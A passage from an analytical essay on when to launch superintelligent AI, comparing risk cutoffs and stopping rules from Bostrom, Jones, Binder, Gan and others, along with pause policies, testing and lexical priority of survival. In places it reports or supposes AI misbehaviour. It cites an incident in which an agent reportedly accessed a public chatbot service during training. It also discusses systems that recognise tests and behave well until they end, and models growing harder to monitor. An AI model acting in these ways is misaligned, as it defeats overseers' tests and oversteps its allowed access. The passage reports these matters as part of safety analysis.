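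The cutoffs are much higher if AI also makes people live longer. When Jones assumes that AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the cutoff for 10% growth rises to 29.0% with $\gamma = 2$ and 26.5% with $\gamma = 3$. He explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". A second car is worth less to its owner than the first, so extra wealth does little to make up for a risk of death. But the planner can weigh extra years of life directly against the years put at risk.

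We can see roughly where Jones's 25% comes from by ignoring consumption. His discount rate, after allowing for births, is 1%. Adding the death rate gives 2% without AI and 1.5% with it, so the cutoff is $1 - 1.5/2 = 25\%$, and greater wealth accounts for the other few points. The discounted version of Bostrom's inequality uses the same formula, and gives a cutoff of 69% with a 1% discount rate and Bostrom's death rates. Most of the gap between Jones's 25% and Bostrom's 97% therefore comes from how much longer they think people would live and whether they discount the future.

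### When the two readings disagree

Suppose a launch has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone and otherwise extends the average remaining life from 40 years to 60. People now alive can expect $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 60 = 40$ more years on average, the same as without the launch. But humanity's chance of surviving the century drops from 90.5% to 66.7%, even if successful AI removes every other danger. The launch would improve humanity's odds only if background risk were above 33% over the century, or about 0.4% a year. That is four times the rate in the worked example, and Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI total only about 8% for the century.

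| Extinction risk at launch | Expected years if success gives 60 | Expected years if success gives 1,400 | Humanity's chance of surviving the century |
|---|---|---|---|
| No launch | 40 | 40 | 90.5% |
| 5% | 57 | 1,330 | 95% |
| 20% | 48 | 1,120 | 80% |
| 33.3% | 40 | 933 | 66.7% |
| 90% | 6 | 140 | 10% |

At a 5% risk, launching is better than never launching, whether survival means people now alive or humanity as a whole. If success would give people 1,400 years of life, then at any risk between about 9.5% and 97%, launching is better than never launching for people now alive but worse for humanity. Nearly all the estimates people argue about, from Ord's 10% upwards, are in that range.

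The two readings can also conflict in the opposite direction. Suppose AI with a 5% transition risk removed the background risk but did nothing for medicine. Humanity's chance of surviving the century would go up, as in the worked example. People now alive would accept a 5% chance of immediate death in return for a slightly lower risk each year. If the 0.1% annual background risk is added to an ordinary death rate of 2.5% a year, their life expectancy would fall from about 38.5 years to 38.

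The gap between the cutoffs matters because whoever decides to launch also has their own survival at stake. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. He warned that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. For example, a selfish developer with a 97% cutoff wouldn't launch a system that was 99% likely to kill everyone. If better techniques cut the risk to 60%, the developer would launch, and humanity would be in much more danger than if the techniques had never existed.

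### What a long future is worth

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) made the best-known argument for putting humanity's survival first. He starts with an apparent case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about $10^{13}$ stars. If each could support ten billion people, a civilisation spread across it would contain $10^{23}$ people at a time. Every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. A utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible might conclude that nothing matters more than developing technology quickly.

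Bostrom thinks this would be a mistake, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future could last a billion years at a steady level of value, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that value, as would a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of losing everything. He concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. In the worked example, waiting ten years to build AI raises humanity's chance of survival by 3.5 percentage points. By this reasoning, the same improvement would be worth a wait of 35 million years.

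That figure depends on the future being extremely long. If a permanent background risk of 0.1% a year limited humanity's expected future to a thousand years, reducing risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about ten years. Someone who shares Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils should therefore find the argument much weaker, though they would still have reason to care about more than the present generation.

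The 2003 paper also discusses the person-affecting view, in a section that anticipates much of the 2026 paper. Bostrom says that if present people have no prospect of unusually long lives, each of them would lose about 40 years of life in an extinction. That would be a terrible disaster, but he puts it in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease. If they might live to benefit from very advanced technology, they have far more to lose from both extinction and delay. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against that of dying in a catastrophe, whereas a total utilitarian, who counts all possible lives, should always choose safety over speed.

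A view that cares about people can still leave out those who will live in the future. Bostrom's explanation is that almost any large decision affects who has children and when, and therefore which people are born. If we delay AI by ten years, the children of 2100 will be different individuals from those who would have been born without the delay. Neither group can complain that the decision made them worse off, because they wouldn't have existed under the other decision.

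Counting future people can either raise or lower the cutoff. When Jones has the planner give more weight to the future, the cutoff for $\gamma = 3$ falls from 2.6% to 0.9% if AI brings infinite consumption without lengthening lives. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 27% to 91%, because every later generation benefits from the longer lives too. In a simpler version, the same number of people are born each year and live for a fixed time. Doubling their lifespan doubles the number alive at any moment, so a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it.

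That gamble makes sense only if the choice is now or never. If humanity can get the same longer lives a few decades later at a much lower risk, almost everyone who will ever live still benefits, and the advice in *Astronomical Waste* is better. Jones himself says it may be best to delay until the risk can't be lowered any further. Bostrom's 2026 timing models address the separate question of how long to wait for the sake of people now alive. At the death rate in his model, about 22% of the people alive at the start of a ten-year wait would die before it ended.

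### A certain loss of 97% of humanity

Bostrom writes in a footnote to his 2026 paper that the probability of doom could more generally stand for the expected fraction of people who die when superintelligence is launched. This started an argument about what the 97% means. One reader applied the footnote to a launch that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years. The average is $0.03 \times 1400 = 42$ years, slightly more than 40, so the launch passes the go/no-go test. The reader expected nearly everyone to find this morally horrible.

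He then argued that Bostrom's original gamble is even worse. The deal that certainly kills 97% of people leaves a few hundred million who can have children and rebuild, while a 97% chance of extinction most likely leaves nobody. Anyone who gives even slight weight to future generations should therefore prefer the massacre to the gamble, which means the gamble is unacceptable if the massacre is.

Bostrom answered that the model was meant to show only that, on its stated assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. His later models include factors missing from this one. He also thinks there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected results are the same. Such a massacre also leads to extremely unequal outcomes, which bothers some people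 even when everyone had an equal chance of surviving beforehand.

These answers deal with part of the objection. Most people think killing is worse than allowing a risk, so the gamble could be more acceptable than the massacre even though it is worse for future generations. But the reader pointed out that the later models have the same problem at different percentages. In one case he calculated, the risk starts at 50% and safety progress is 5% a year, and the best time to launch for present people comes while the risk is still 32%. Jones raises the same issue about his own planner, who treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. He notes that many people feel the two shouldn't be equivalent, which could lead to lower cutoffs.

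The example is also a problem for the view that only humanity's survival matters. The massacre wouldn't count as an existential catastrophe, since humanity could recover from it. If the few hundred million survivors were safe from then on, humanity's chance of survival would be close to 100%, higher than the 90.5% for never building, so the massacre would easily satisfy the comparative clause. The view therefore leads to a conclusion at least as horrible as the one the reader found in Bostrom's model.

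### Whether people would take the bet

Present people care about more than life expectancy. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to the paper, the mathematician Haggstrom imagines asking an ordinary person how high a chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He doubts they would say 95%, 20% or even 1%, and thinks they would more likely find the question absurd. A defender of the model could reply that people are confused about what they want. Haggstrom calls this paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects a kind that would impose a 95% chance of death on everyone.

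His guess about the answers is probably right, but it isn't clear what they would tell us. Someone who cares only about their own years of life and refuses even a 1% risk must think that 1,400 years are worth barely 1% more than 40. That is hard to believe of a person who would have heart surgery to gain a decade. They might instead doubt that AI would deliver the extra years, or care about things the calculation leaves out, such as their children's lives or the continuation of the world they know.

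Bostrom thinks the effects of concern for others roughly cancel out, because old people who would gain from an early launch care about their grandchildren, and young people who would gain from a later one care about their grandparents. Haggstrom objects that this covers only concern for people who are already alive. He is an existing person who cares about future generations, and the analysis leaves that preference out.

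Another critic imagined everyone becoming infertile but living happily until they died. On a view that counts only the well-being of present people, little would be wrong with this, yet almost any politician would call it a catastrophe. Defenders of Bostrom's approach point to falling birth rates and to how little governments spend on the distant future. Bostrom says that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that actual governments come closer to it than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Both sides could be right, since a person can care much less about humanity's future than about their own family without being indifferent to extinction.

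Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of setting himself up for a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. This seems partly fair. Bostrom states in the subtitle and near the beginning that he is considering only existing people, so careful readers know what he is assuming. But he also writes, without that restriction, that surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence, which is true only from the point of view of individual patients.

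A simple extension of the model shows how much concern for humanity it would take to change the result. Let $W$ be the number of years of their own life that a person would give up to secure humanity's survival over the century. With the 9.5% background risk from the worked example, that person should favour launching when

$$(1-x)(1400 + W) > 40 + 0.905\,W.$$

Someone who would sacrifice their remaining 40 years for humanity, but no more, has a cutoff of 95%, hardly lower than a completely selfish person's. The cutoff is 53% if $W$ is 1,400 and about 17.5% if $W$ is 14,000. As $W$ grows, the cutoff approaches 9.5%, the figure for humanity alone.

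The first person's high cutoff depends on how much the model assumes they value living 1,400 years. If that life were worth only twice as much to them as the 40 years they already expect, they would accept a risk of up to 50% when considering only themselves, and up to 37% with the same concern for humanity.

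## When safety work keeps pace with AI capability

The risk cutoffs for present people and for humanity apply to a choice between launching AI now and never launching it. A developer that can wait also has to decide when to launch, and the best time depends on how quickly safety work lowers the risk.

A developer might say that its safety work is keeping pace because the risk of catastrophe is below some fixed level, because that risk is falling, or because waiting another year would lower the overall chance of survival. Only the last reason follows from the goal of making survival as likely as possible.

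When safety work is reducing the transition risk, developers have a reason to wait, and the faster the risk falls, the stronger that reason is. If the risk is 50% and safety work cuts it by a fifth each year, waiting a year lowers it to 40%. A developer that launched today because the risk was falling would miss that reduction.

A fixed limit on transition risk can be too loose or too strict. Suppose the limit is 5% and background risk is 0.1% a year. If the transition risk has just reached 5% and is halving every year, waiting another year would cut it by 2.5 percentage points and add only 0.1 points of background risk, so launching at the limit is too early. If the transition risk is stuck at 6% because researchers have run out of ideas, the limit blocks the launch forever while background risk accumulates.

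### How long humanity should wait

Binder's 2021 model turns the comparison between waiting and launching into a rule for when to stop waiting. Let $h$ be the yearly background risk and $p(t)$ the transition risk if the launch happens after $t$ years. If success removes all background risk, humanity survives by getting through the wait and then through the launch:

$$S(t) = e^{-ht}\,(1 - p(t)).$$

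Suppose the transition risk falls at a continuous rate $r$, so that $p(t) = p_0 e^{-rt}$. A fall of 20% a year corresponds to $r = -\ln 0.8 \approx 0.223$. Waiting slightly longer then changes the chance of survival at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = e^{-ht}\,[\,rp - h(1-p)\,].$$

The term $rp$ is the transition risk that safety work is removing per year. The term $h(1-p)$ is the yearly chance that some other disaster destroys a humanity that would have come through the launch. Waiting helps as long as $rp$ is larger, and the two are equal when

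$$p = \frac{h}{h+r}.$$

If the transition risk starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year, and the background risk is 0.1% a year, humanity should launch when the transition risk reaches 0.45%. That takes about 21 years and gives a 97.5% chance of survival, compared with 50% for launching at once. In Binder's example, the background risk is the same but the transition risk falls by only 10% a year, so humanity should launch when the transition risk reaches about 1%.

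Being somewhat too cautious does little harm in this case. If a government allowed the launch only at 0.1% risk, humanity would wait 28 years and have a 97.2% chance of survival. If the government allowed it at 5%, humanity would wait ten years and have a 94.0% chance. Since nobody knows $h$ or $r$ precisely, this is a decent argument for a strict fixed limit, as long as safety work doesn't stall before the risk falls to that limit.

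Binder also found that if background risk never drops below some positive level, humanity should eventually launch the system no matter how dangerous it is, because humanity would otherwise be certain to die out. People who expect to lower background risk by other means have no reason to accept the premise that it will always stay above such a level.

### How long people now alive should wait

Bostrom derives a similar rule for people now alive. With $m_0$ (2.5%) and $m_1$ (about 0.07%) again standing for the yearly chance of death before and after a successful launch, they should stop waiting when

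$$\frac{rp}{m_1} + 1 = \frac{m_0(1-p)}{m_1}.$$

The left side is what another year of waiting gives them, which is a better chance of the 1,400 years that success brings, plus the year itself. The right side is what they lose by possibly dying before the launch. Rearranged, the rule is to launch when

$$p = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}.$$

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year, the equation puts the launch at 7.3 years, when the risk is 9.8%. Both sides of the equation then equal about 32 years of life.

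| Launch date | Risk at launch | Expected years for people now alive | Humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 700 | 50% |
| After 7.3 years | 9.8% | 1,059 | 89.6% |
| After 21 years | 0.45% | 838 | 97.5% |
| After 40 years | under 0.01% | 540 | 96.1% |
| Never | (none) | 40 | 90.5% over a century |

Waiting 21 years is better for present people than launching now, even though about 41% of them would die before the launch. But waiting 7.3 years is best for them, giving them on average 221 more years of life than waiting 21 years. Launching then would leave humanity slightly less likely to survive the century than if nobody ever built AI. It would therefore fail the comparative clause, if survival means humanity's survival and the baseline is never building AI.

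The rule for humanity is the rule for individuals with $h$ in place of $m_0$ and zero in place of $m_1$. The answers differ so much because an individual's yearly risk of death is 25 times humanity's background risk. If AI only halved the background risk, and we wanted humanity to last as long as possible on average, then by the same formula we should launch after about 24 years, at 0.22% risk.

Discounting makes little difference to the best date for present people. At a discount rate of 3% a year, they should wait 7.8 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, they should wait only 5.6 years, because discounting makes the better life worth less the longer it is postponed. Even if that life were infinitely good, they should still wait about four years at the same discount rate, until the risk is just under 20%, because until then safety work improves their chance of reaching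 it faster than death and discounting reduce its value.

### Why fast and slow safety progress both shorten the wait

Bostrom found that present people should launch early if safety work is very fast or very slow. His formula, together with the one for humanity, gives these results for an initial risk of 50%:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay for people now alive | Their risk at launch | Best delay for humanity | Humanity's risk at launch |
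|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 3.1 years | 0.04% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 8.4 years | 0.14% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 9.8% | 21 years | 0.45% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 18.6% | 38 years | 0.94% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 31.8% | 64 years | 1.9% |
| 2% | none | 50% | 117 years | 4.7% |

The longest waits come at intermediate rates of safety progress. Fast progress soon makes the risk so low that further waiting gains little, while with slow progress, more people die during the wait than the added safety would save.

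For humanity, slow progress favours an immediate launch only in extreme cases. At a 50% risk, $r$ would have to be no greater than $h$, so safety work would have to be cutting the risk by 0.1% a year or less. (These delays count survival over an unlimited future. Someone who cared only about the next century would never launch at 2% progress, since the risk would still be too high by the end of it.)

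The advice to launch early when progress is slow is hard to reconcile with the pace clause. A developer whose safety research is getting almost nowhere is not keeping pace in any ordinary sense, yet present people would do best on average if that developer launched a system with a 50% chance of killing them. Bostrom recommends never launching in just one corner case, where the initial risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing. Anyone who wants the pace clause to prevent reckless launches therefore needs to apply the rule to humanity or add a fixed limit.

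### Counting lost growth

Jones's planner, who cares about wealth as well as lives, has another reason not to wait, because delaying AI delays economic growth. Houlden's post *The AI Dilemma* (2024), named after Jones's paper, adds pauses to Jones's model. In this version, AI raises growth from 2% to 30% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year it runs. A six-month pause lowers that yearly risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%.

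The pause makes the planner better off only if extra consumption loses its value fairly slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. At best, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%. When it does harm, the loss is around 0.4%, because the pause postpones growth, which the survival condition doesn't include.

Houlden then let the planner choose how long to pause, with the yearly risk falling by about 10% or 20% for each year of pausing. A pause seemed worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and the planner either discounted little or kept valuing extra consumption. Worthwhile pauses could be long, and one of 13 years reduced the yearly risk from 1% to 0.27%. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction because the code had searched for a local optimum instead of a global one. New code showed that pausing was also optimal for some other parameter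 values.

A local search considers only slightly longer or shorter pauses, so it can miss a long pause that is much better. The stopping rule can go wrong in the same way, as Binder acknowledged in a footnote. Suppose the transition risk will stay at 20% for five years and then drop to 5% after a breakthrough. Waiting one more year wouldn't reduce this risk, so a developer who looked only a year ahead would launch now, with an 80% chance of survival. Waiting for the breakthrough would raise that chance to 94.5%. The rule is reliable when safety progress is steady or slowing, but not when the largest gains come later.

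### When in development to pause

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once a deployable superintelligent system exists. Before then, in what he calls Phase 1, researchers have only weaker systems and theory to work with, so progress is moderate. In Phase 2, they can examine the system itself, test it in confinement, and use its abilities to help with their work.

He divides Phase 2 into four parts. Progress is very rapid for a few weeks or months (2a) and still fast for about another year (2b). It then slows to roughly the Phase 1 rate for several years as researchers use up the easier problems (2c) and then becomes very slow (2d).

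Suppose the risk is 20% when the system first exists, and safety work reduces it at a yearly rate of 70% for three months, 50% for the next year, 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. For people now alive, the best time to launch is after 15 months, when the risk is 7.4%, because progress then becomes too slow to make up for deaths during the wait. For humanity, the best time is five years later, when the risk is 4.4%. Bostrom's own scenarios consider only people now alive, and the best pause in them is often months or a few years.

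He also finds that hurrying through Phase 1 can be worthwhile. If safety researchers learn much more from the finished system than from its predecessors, reaching it sooner leaves time for a pause without making people wait longer overall. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to the capability and then be prepared to slow down before deploying it fully.

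This advice depends on nearly all the danger coming at launch. A developer that can't safely train and test a system has no safe period before launch in which to study it. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, one of OpenAI's agents gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it happened before deployment, a stage to which Bostrom's model assigns no risk from the system itself.

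In the economic model by Gan, by contrast, danger accumulates throughout development. A month of pausing is worth

$$v = mA - w,$$

where $m$ is the fraction by which a month of safety work lowers all later risk, $A$ is the total risk still ahead, and $w$ is the monthly risk from the models already in use. Early on, $A$ is large and $w$ is small. Later, much of the danger has passed and the current models are themselves dangerous, so a pause is worth less and can eventually do harm.

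Gan quantifies this using the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, going from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top experts at almost everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety research, reduces the risk to 15%. Starting the pause later does no better, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end.

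| Productivity of safety research by the end | Safety knowledge that still works by the end | Best month to start the pause | Catastrophe risk with that pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 27% |

A late pause is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and half of what researchers learned from earlier models stops being useful. Even then, pausing at month 9.2 lowers the risk by only about three points more than pausing immediately. These results cover one scenario, and Gan describes the numbers as judgments rather than estimates. But they suggest that the case for hurrying through Phase 1 is weaker than the case for pausing before deployment, because hurrying gives up an early pause, which may help more than a late one.

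### Letting test results decide the date

So far, the decision-maker has known the risk and planned a date in advance. Bostrom also considers one who doesn't know how dangerous the system is and learns from tests. When the system first exists, its risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and each is equally likely. Safety work then lowers the risk, and researchers run a test every time it has fallen by another fifth. A system with risk $r$ fails a test with probability $r$ and passes with probability $1-r$. (Here $r$ is a level of risk, not the rate at which risk falls.)

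The average risk starts at 50% and falls to 40% by the first test. If the system passes, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to about 24%, because safe systems pass more often than dangerous ones. If it fails, the estimate rises to 64%. A system that passes the first two tests has an estimated risk of about 13%.

When a developer can test a system, letting the results decide when to launch is better than fixing a date. The developer launches sooner if the system keeps passing and keeps working on it if it fails. In Bostrom's calculations, testing sometimes shortens the expected wait and sometimes lowers the risk at launch, and either way it makes people better off on average. The tests can distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

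He adds that testing is useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. Testing also requires dangerous systems to fail more often than safe ones. If a system can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, a pass is much weaker evidence of safety. In the extreme case where all seven kinds of system pass equally often, the estimate stays at 40% after the first test, whatever the result. Even after many passes, a developer would have learned nothing from the tests about whether its safety work was keeping pace.

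### Whether risk falls smoothly

The stopping rules assume that risk falls at a steady rate while a finished system awaits launch. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar assumption. In its model of a race to build advanced AI, the chance that the AI is aligned rises with the time spent on safety research, at a fixed, positive learning rate.

In practice, developers keep making their systems more capable while safety researchers work. If safety work cuts the risk by 20% a year but growing capability raises it by 25%, the risk stays the same, since $0.8 \times 1.25 = 1$. Delaying the launch under those conditions only adds background risk. Waiting reduces the risk from AI only if the developer stops increasing capability, or slows its growth enough that safety work lowers the risk faster than capability raises it.

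In Gan's more extreme scenario, safety knowledge grows every month, but at full speed the monthly hazard rate still rises from 0.0047 to 1.20, and three quarters of the total danger comes in the last three months. Someone who checked only whether safety research was advancing would miss this rise.

Gan writes that no one has measured how much safety research reduces risk, and estimates it by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a strict safety regime would reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%. If that regime amounts to a year's pause, a month of ordinary safety work removes 8.3% of later risk, or about 64% in a year. The worked example assumes 20% a year, less than a third of that rate. For people alive today facing an initial risk of 50%, the faster rate would shorten the best wait from 7.3 years to about three.

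This uncertainty also makes it hard to promise a fixed level of risk. Gan considers a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk from each of three companies below about 1.6% and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. To stay below that ceiling, safety researchers have to halve the risk from the most advanced model almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so they need at least 17 of the 30 months available. If their work is much less than 60% as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

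### Evidence that safety methods are falling behind

OpenAI stated in November 2026 that models "have become increasingly difficult to monitor as they have grown more capable", so it wants the criteria for passing the first agreed capability threshold to focus on whether developers can monitor their models. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman also expected monitoring and alignment to be the limiting factors for progress in the near term.

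OpenAI's statement includes no data on monitoring, so we can't tell how much harder it has become or how quickly. The statement is still worth taking seriously because OpenAI sells these models and has an incentive to call them easy to supervise, yet it says they are getting harder to monitor. OpenAI would also benefit from shared limits, since it complains that its own September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, but it could have argued for those limits without admitting to a problem with its own models.

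Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects current methods of checking whether models are aligned to degrade further, Free Press Journal reports. He also expects models to become more aware of when developers are evaluating or training them. Bostrom's testing policy relies on a link between danger and failed tests, which these changes would weaken. Pachocki expects AI to help with safety research too, but probably not by enough to match the potential acceleration in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. He believes a surge of advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027.

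Amodei is more hopeful and argues, according to Gan, that current models have greatly raised the productivity of safety research over the past few years. He and Pachocki could both be right, because safety work can speed up and still fall further behind AI capability. The stopping rule depends on whether the risk from the system awaiting launch is falling, and neither of them gives a numerical estimate of that.

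Capability is easier to track than safety. OpenAI published its models' perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts the next piece of text. On a logarithmic scale where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, the company saw "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics. Nobody knew in advance that these abilities would appear at those scores. Pachocki expects more to emerge between 0.68 and 0.7. Free Press Journal notes that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

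If dangerous abilities arrive this way, risk won't change smoothly even when perplexity does. A developer could follow the stopping rule correctly for the abilities it knows about, then find that its next model has a new one that its safeguards weren't designed to handle. This favours checking safety at each new level of capability, as OpenAI proposes, over calculating a launch date years ahead.

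Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of capability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training and from models that reason step by step. He also reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though he doubts it. Different companies' scores are hard to compare, and Pachocki acknowledges, according to Mint's *Explained*, that nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach that score, small improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability. A company could therefore make its models much more dangerous without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone.

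The pauses so far are short compared with the waits in these models. Anthropic is delaying pretraining by six weeks, and the company told TechCrunch that it made the decision independently of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom. If safety work reduces risk by 20% a year, six weeks would lower a 50% risk to 48.7%. At Gan's much faster rate, the risk would fall to about 44%. Either reduction would benefit humanity far more than six weeks of background risk would harm it, but both remaining risks are high enough that the stopping rule would still require waiting longer.

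## Rules that put survival before every other benefit

Binder's stopping rule depends only on humanity's chance of survival, whereas Jones's planner adds survival, wealth and longer lives into one total. A government deciding about AI could use the chance of survival in at least four ways. It could give survival a heavy weight and add it to everything else it values. It could set a minimum chance of survival and choose the best option that meets it. It could maximise the chance of survival and ignore everything else. Or it could rank survival first and use other benefits only to choose between equally safe options. Philosophers call this ranking lexical priority, or strict priority, because no amount of the lower-ranked benefit can make up for any loss of the higher-ranked one.

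### How the four rules choose

Suppose the government controls all AI development and has five options. The survival figures come from the worked example. The benefit scores are hypothetical and already account for the chance of catastrophe.

| Option | Chance of surviving the century | Expected benefit | Rule that chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 95.0% | 100 | Heavy weight (5 points per percentage point) |
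| Wait 5 years, then build | 97.9% | 75 | Minimum of 97% |
| Wait 10 years, then build | 98.5% | 55 | Strict priority; survival alone (tied) |
| Wait 10 years and ban today's AI tools meanwhile | 98.5% | 40 | Survival alone (tied) |
| Never build | 90.5% | 0 | None |

If each percentage point of survival is worth 5 points of benefit, building now scores $5 \times 95 + 100 = 575$, ahead of 564.5 for waiting five years and 547.5 for waiting ten. A government that requires at least a 97% chance of survival must reject building now, and gets the most benefit from waiting five years. A government that cares only about survival would accept the ten-year wait with or without a ban on today's tools, assuming the ban doesn't affect survival, because it gives no weight to the benefits lost to the ban. Under strict priority, a government would choose the ten-year wait without the ban.

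With a weight of 50 points per percentage point, waiting ten years also has the highest total. For any fixed set of options like this one, a heavy enough weight on survival leads to the same choice as strict priority. The two rules can differ when someone adds a very slightly safer option. Suppose a sixth option gave a 98.6% chance of survival and no other benefit. At 50 points per percentage point, the extra safety would be worth 5 points, far less than the 55 points of benefit lost. Strict priority would still require choosing the sixth option.

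If a rule sets a minimum chance of survival, improvements above the minimum don't count, and the rule can't guide the choice when every option falls short. A minimum of 99% would rule out all five options in the table, including never building. The comparative clause of the survival condition also sets a minimum, equal to the baseline's chance of survival. If the baseline is never building, all four options that involve building AI pass, so the government can't use the clause to choose among them.

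Some rules give special weight to catastrophes but still count other benefits. Even setting aside astronomical stakes, a decision-maker might think that an ordinary weighted average undercounts unlikely disasters. *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* (2000) proposes such a rule, which adds a second term to expected utility to represent a desire to avoid catastrophe.

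### Comparing lists of expected values

Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, explains that giving extinction an infinitely negative value fails to put survival first, because it makes a small risk of extinction as bad as a large one. For example, a doctor can cure a dying patient with any of three drugs, which carry a 20%, a 1% and a 0.000001% chance of a fatal reaction. She should clearly choose the third. But infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so if death is infinitely bad, all three drugs have the same expected value and she may pick any of them. An infinite penalty for extinction would likewise make building advanced AI now and waiting ten years equally bad.

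Lexical expected utility avoids this by giving each option an ordered list of expected values in place of a single number. In the version that Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, describe, option $a$ has the list

$$(U_1(a),\, U_2(a),\, \dots,\, U_K(a)),$$

and $a$ is better than $b$ if, at the first entry where their lists differ, $a$ has the higher value. Dictionaries order words in the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. For the AI options, $U_1$ is the chance of survival and $U_2$ is the expected benefit. Building now has the list (0.950, 100) and the two ten-year options have (0.985, 55) and (0.985, 40), so the first entry eliminates building now and the second entry decides between the other two.

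Blume and colleagues illustrate the method with the economist Chipman's model of an investor who wants above all to avoid ruin. The first utility function is 0 for bankruptcy and 1 for anything else, so its expected value is the chance of staying solvent. The second function increases with wealth. This investor would choose a savings account with a 1% chance of ruin over an investment with a 1.1% chance, even if the investment would otherwise make her a millionaire.

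Goals other than survival can also come first. Chipman considers someone who wants above all to reach a certain level of wealth, and uses this to explain why the same person might buy both insurance and lottery tickets. A person far below the target may have to gamble to have any chance of reaching it, so ranking one goal first doesn't necessarily make people cautious.

### Giving up continuity

Ordinary expected utility theory depends on three axioms, called order, independence and continuity. Lexical expected utility satisfies the first two but not continuity. The order axiom requires a person to be able to rank any two options, with no cycles in the rankings. The independence axiom requires someone who prefers one option to another to keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option.

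Suppose someone prefers C to B and B to A. According to the axiom, as stated in *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination* (Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne, 2023), there must be some probability $\lambda$ at which that person is indifferent between having B for certain and taking a gamble that gives C with probability $\lambda$ and A with probability $1-\lambda$.

In *Catastrophic Risk*, the philosopher Stefánsson gives the example of a project that would raise world GDP by 0.1% but might cause human extinction. Let A be extinction, B the world as it is (assumed, for simplicity, to involve no risk of extinction), and C the slightly richer world. The project is a gamble that leads to C with probability $\lambda$ and to A otherwise. Continuity implies that some risk of extinction is small enough to accept for the extra GDP. Someone who gives survival strict priority rejects the gamble whenever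 $\lambda$ is below 1, however close it gets. When $\lambda$ is exactly 1, the gamble is certain to lead to C, which they prefer to B. So no value of $\lambda$ makes them indifferent between the gamble and B.

Stefánsson thinks some people will find it hard to accept any risk of extinction for 0.1% of GDP, but he reminds them that we might cross a road to pick up a $10 bill despite a small chance of being run over. This is good evidence that most people don't give strict priority to their own survival. It is weaker evidence about the priority they give to humanity's survival, because a pedestrian's death leaves the rest of humanity alive.

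Rejecting continuity isn't obviously irrational. Blume and colleagues cite the view that economists may have assumed it more for mathematical convenience than because people behave that way. They also state a theorem that, for a finite set of outcomes, preferences satisfy order and independence if and only if lists of expected utilities can represent them. Adding continuity reduces each list to a single number.

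### The precautionary principle

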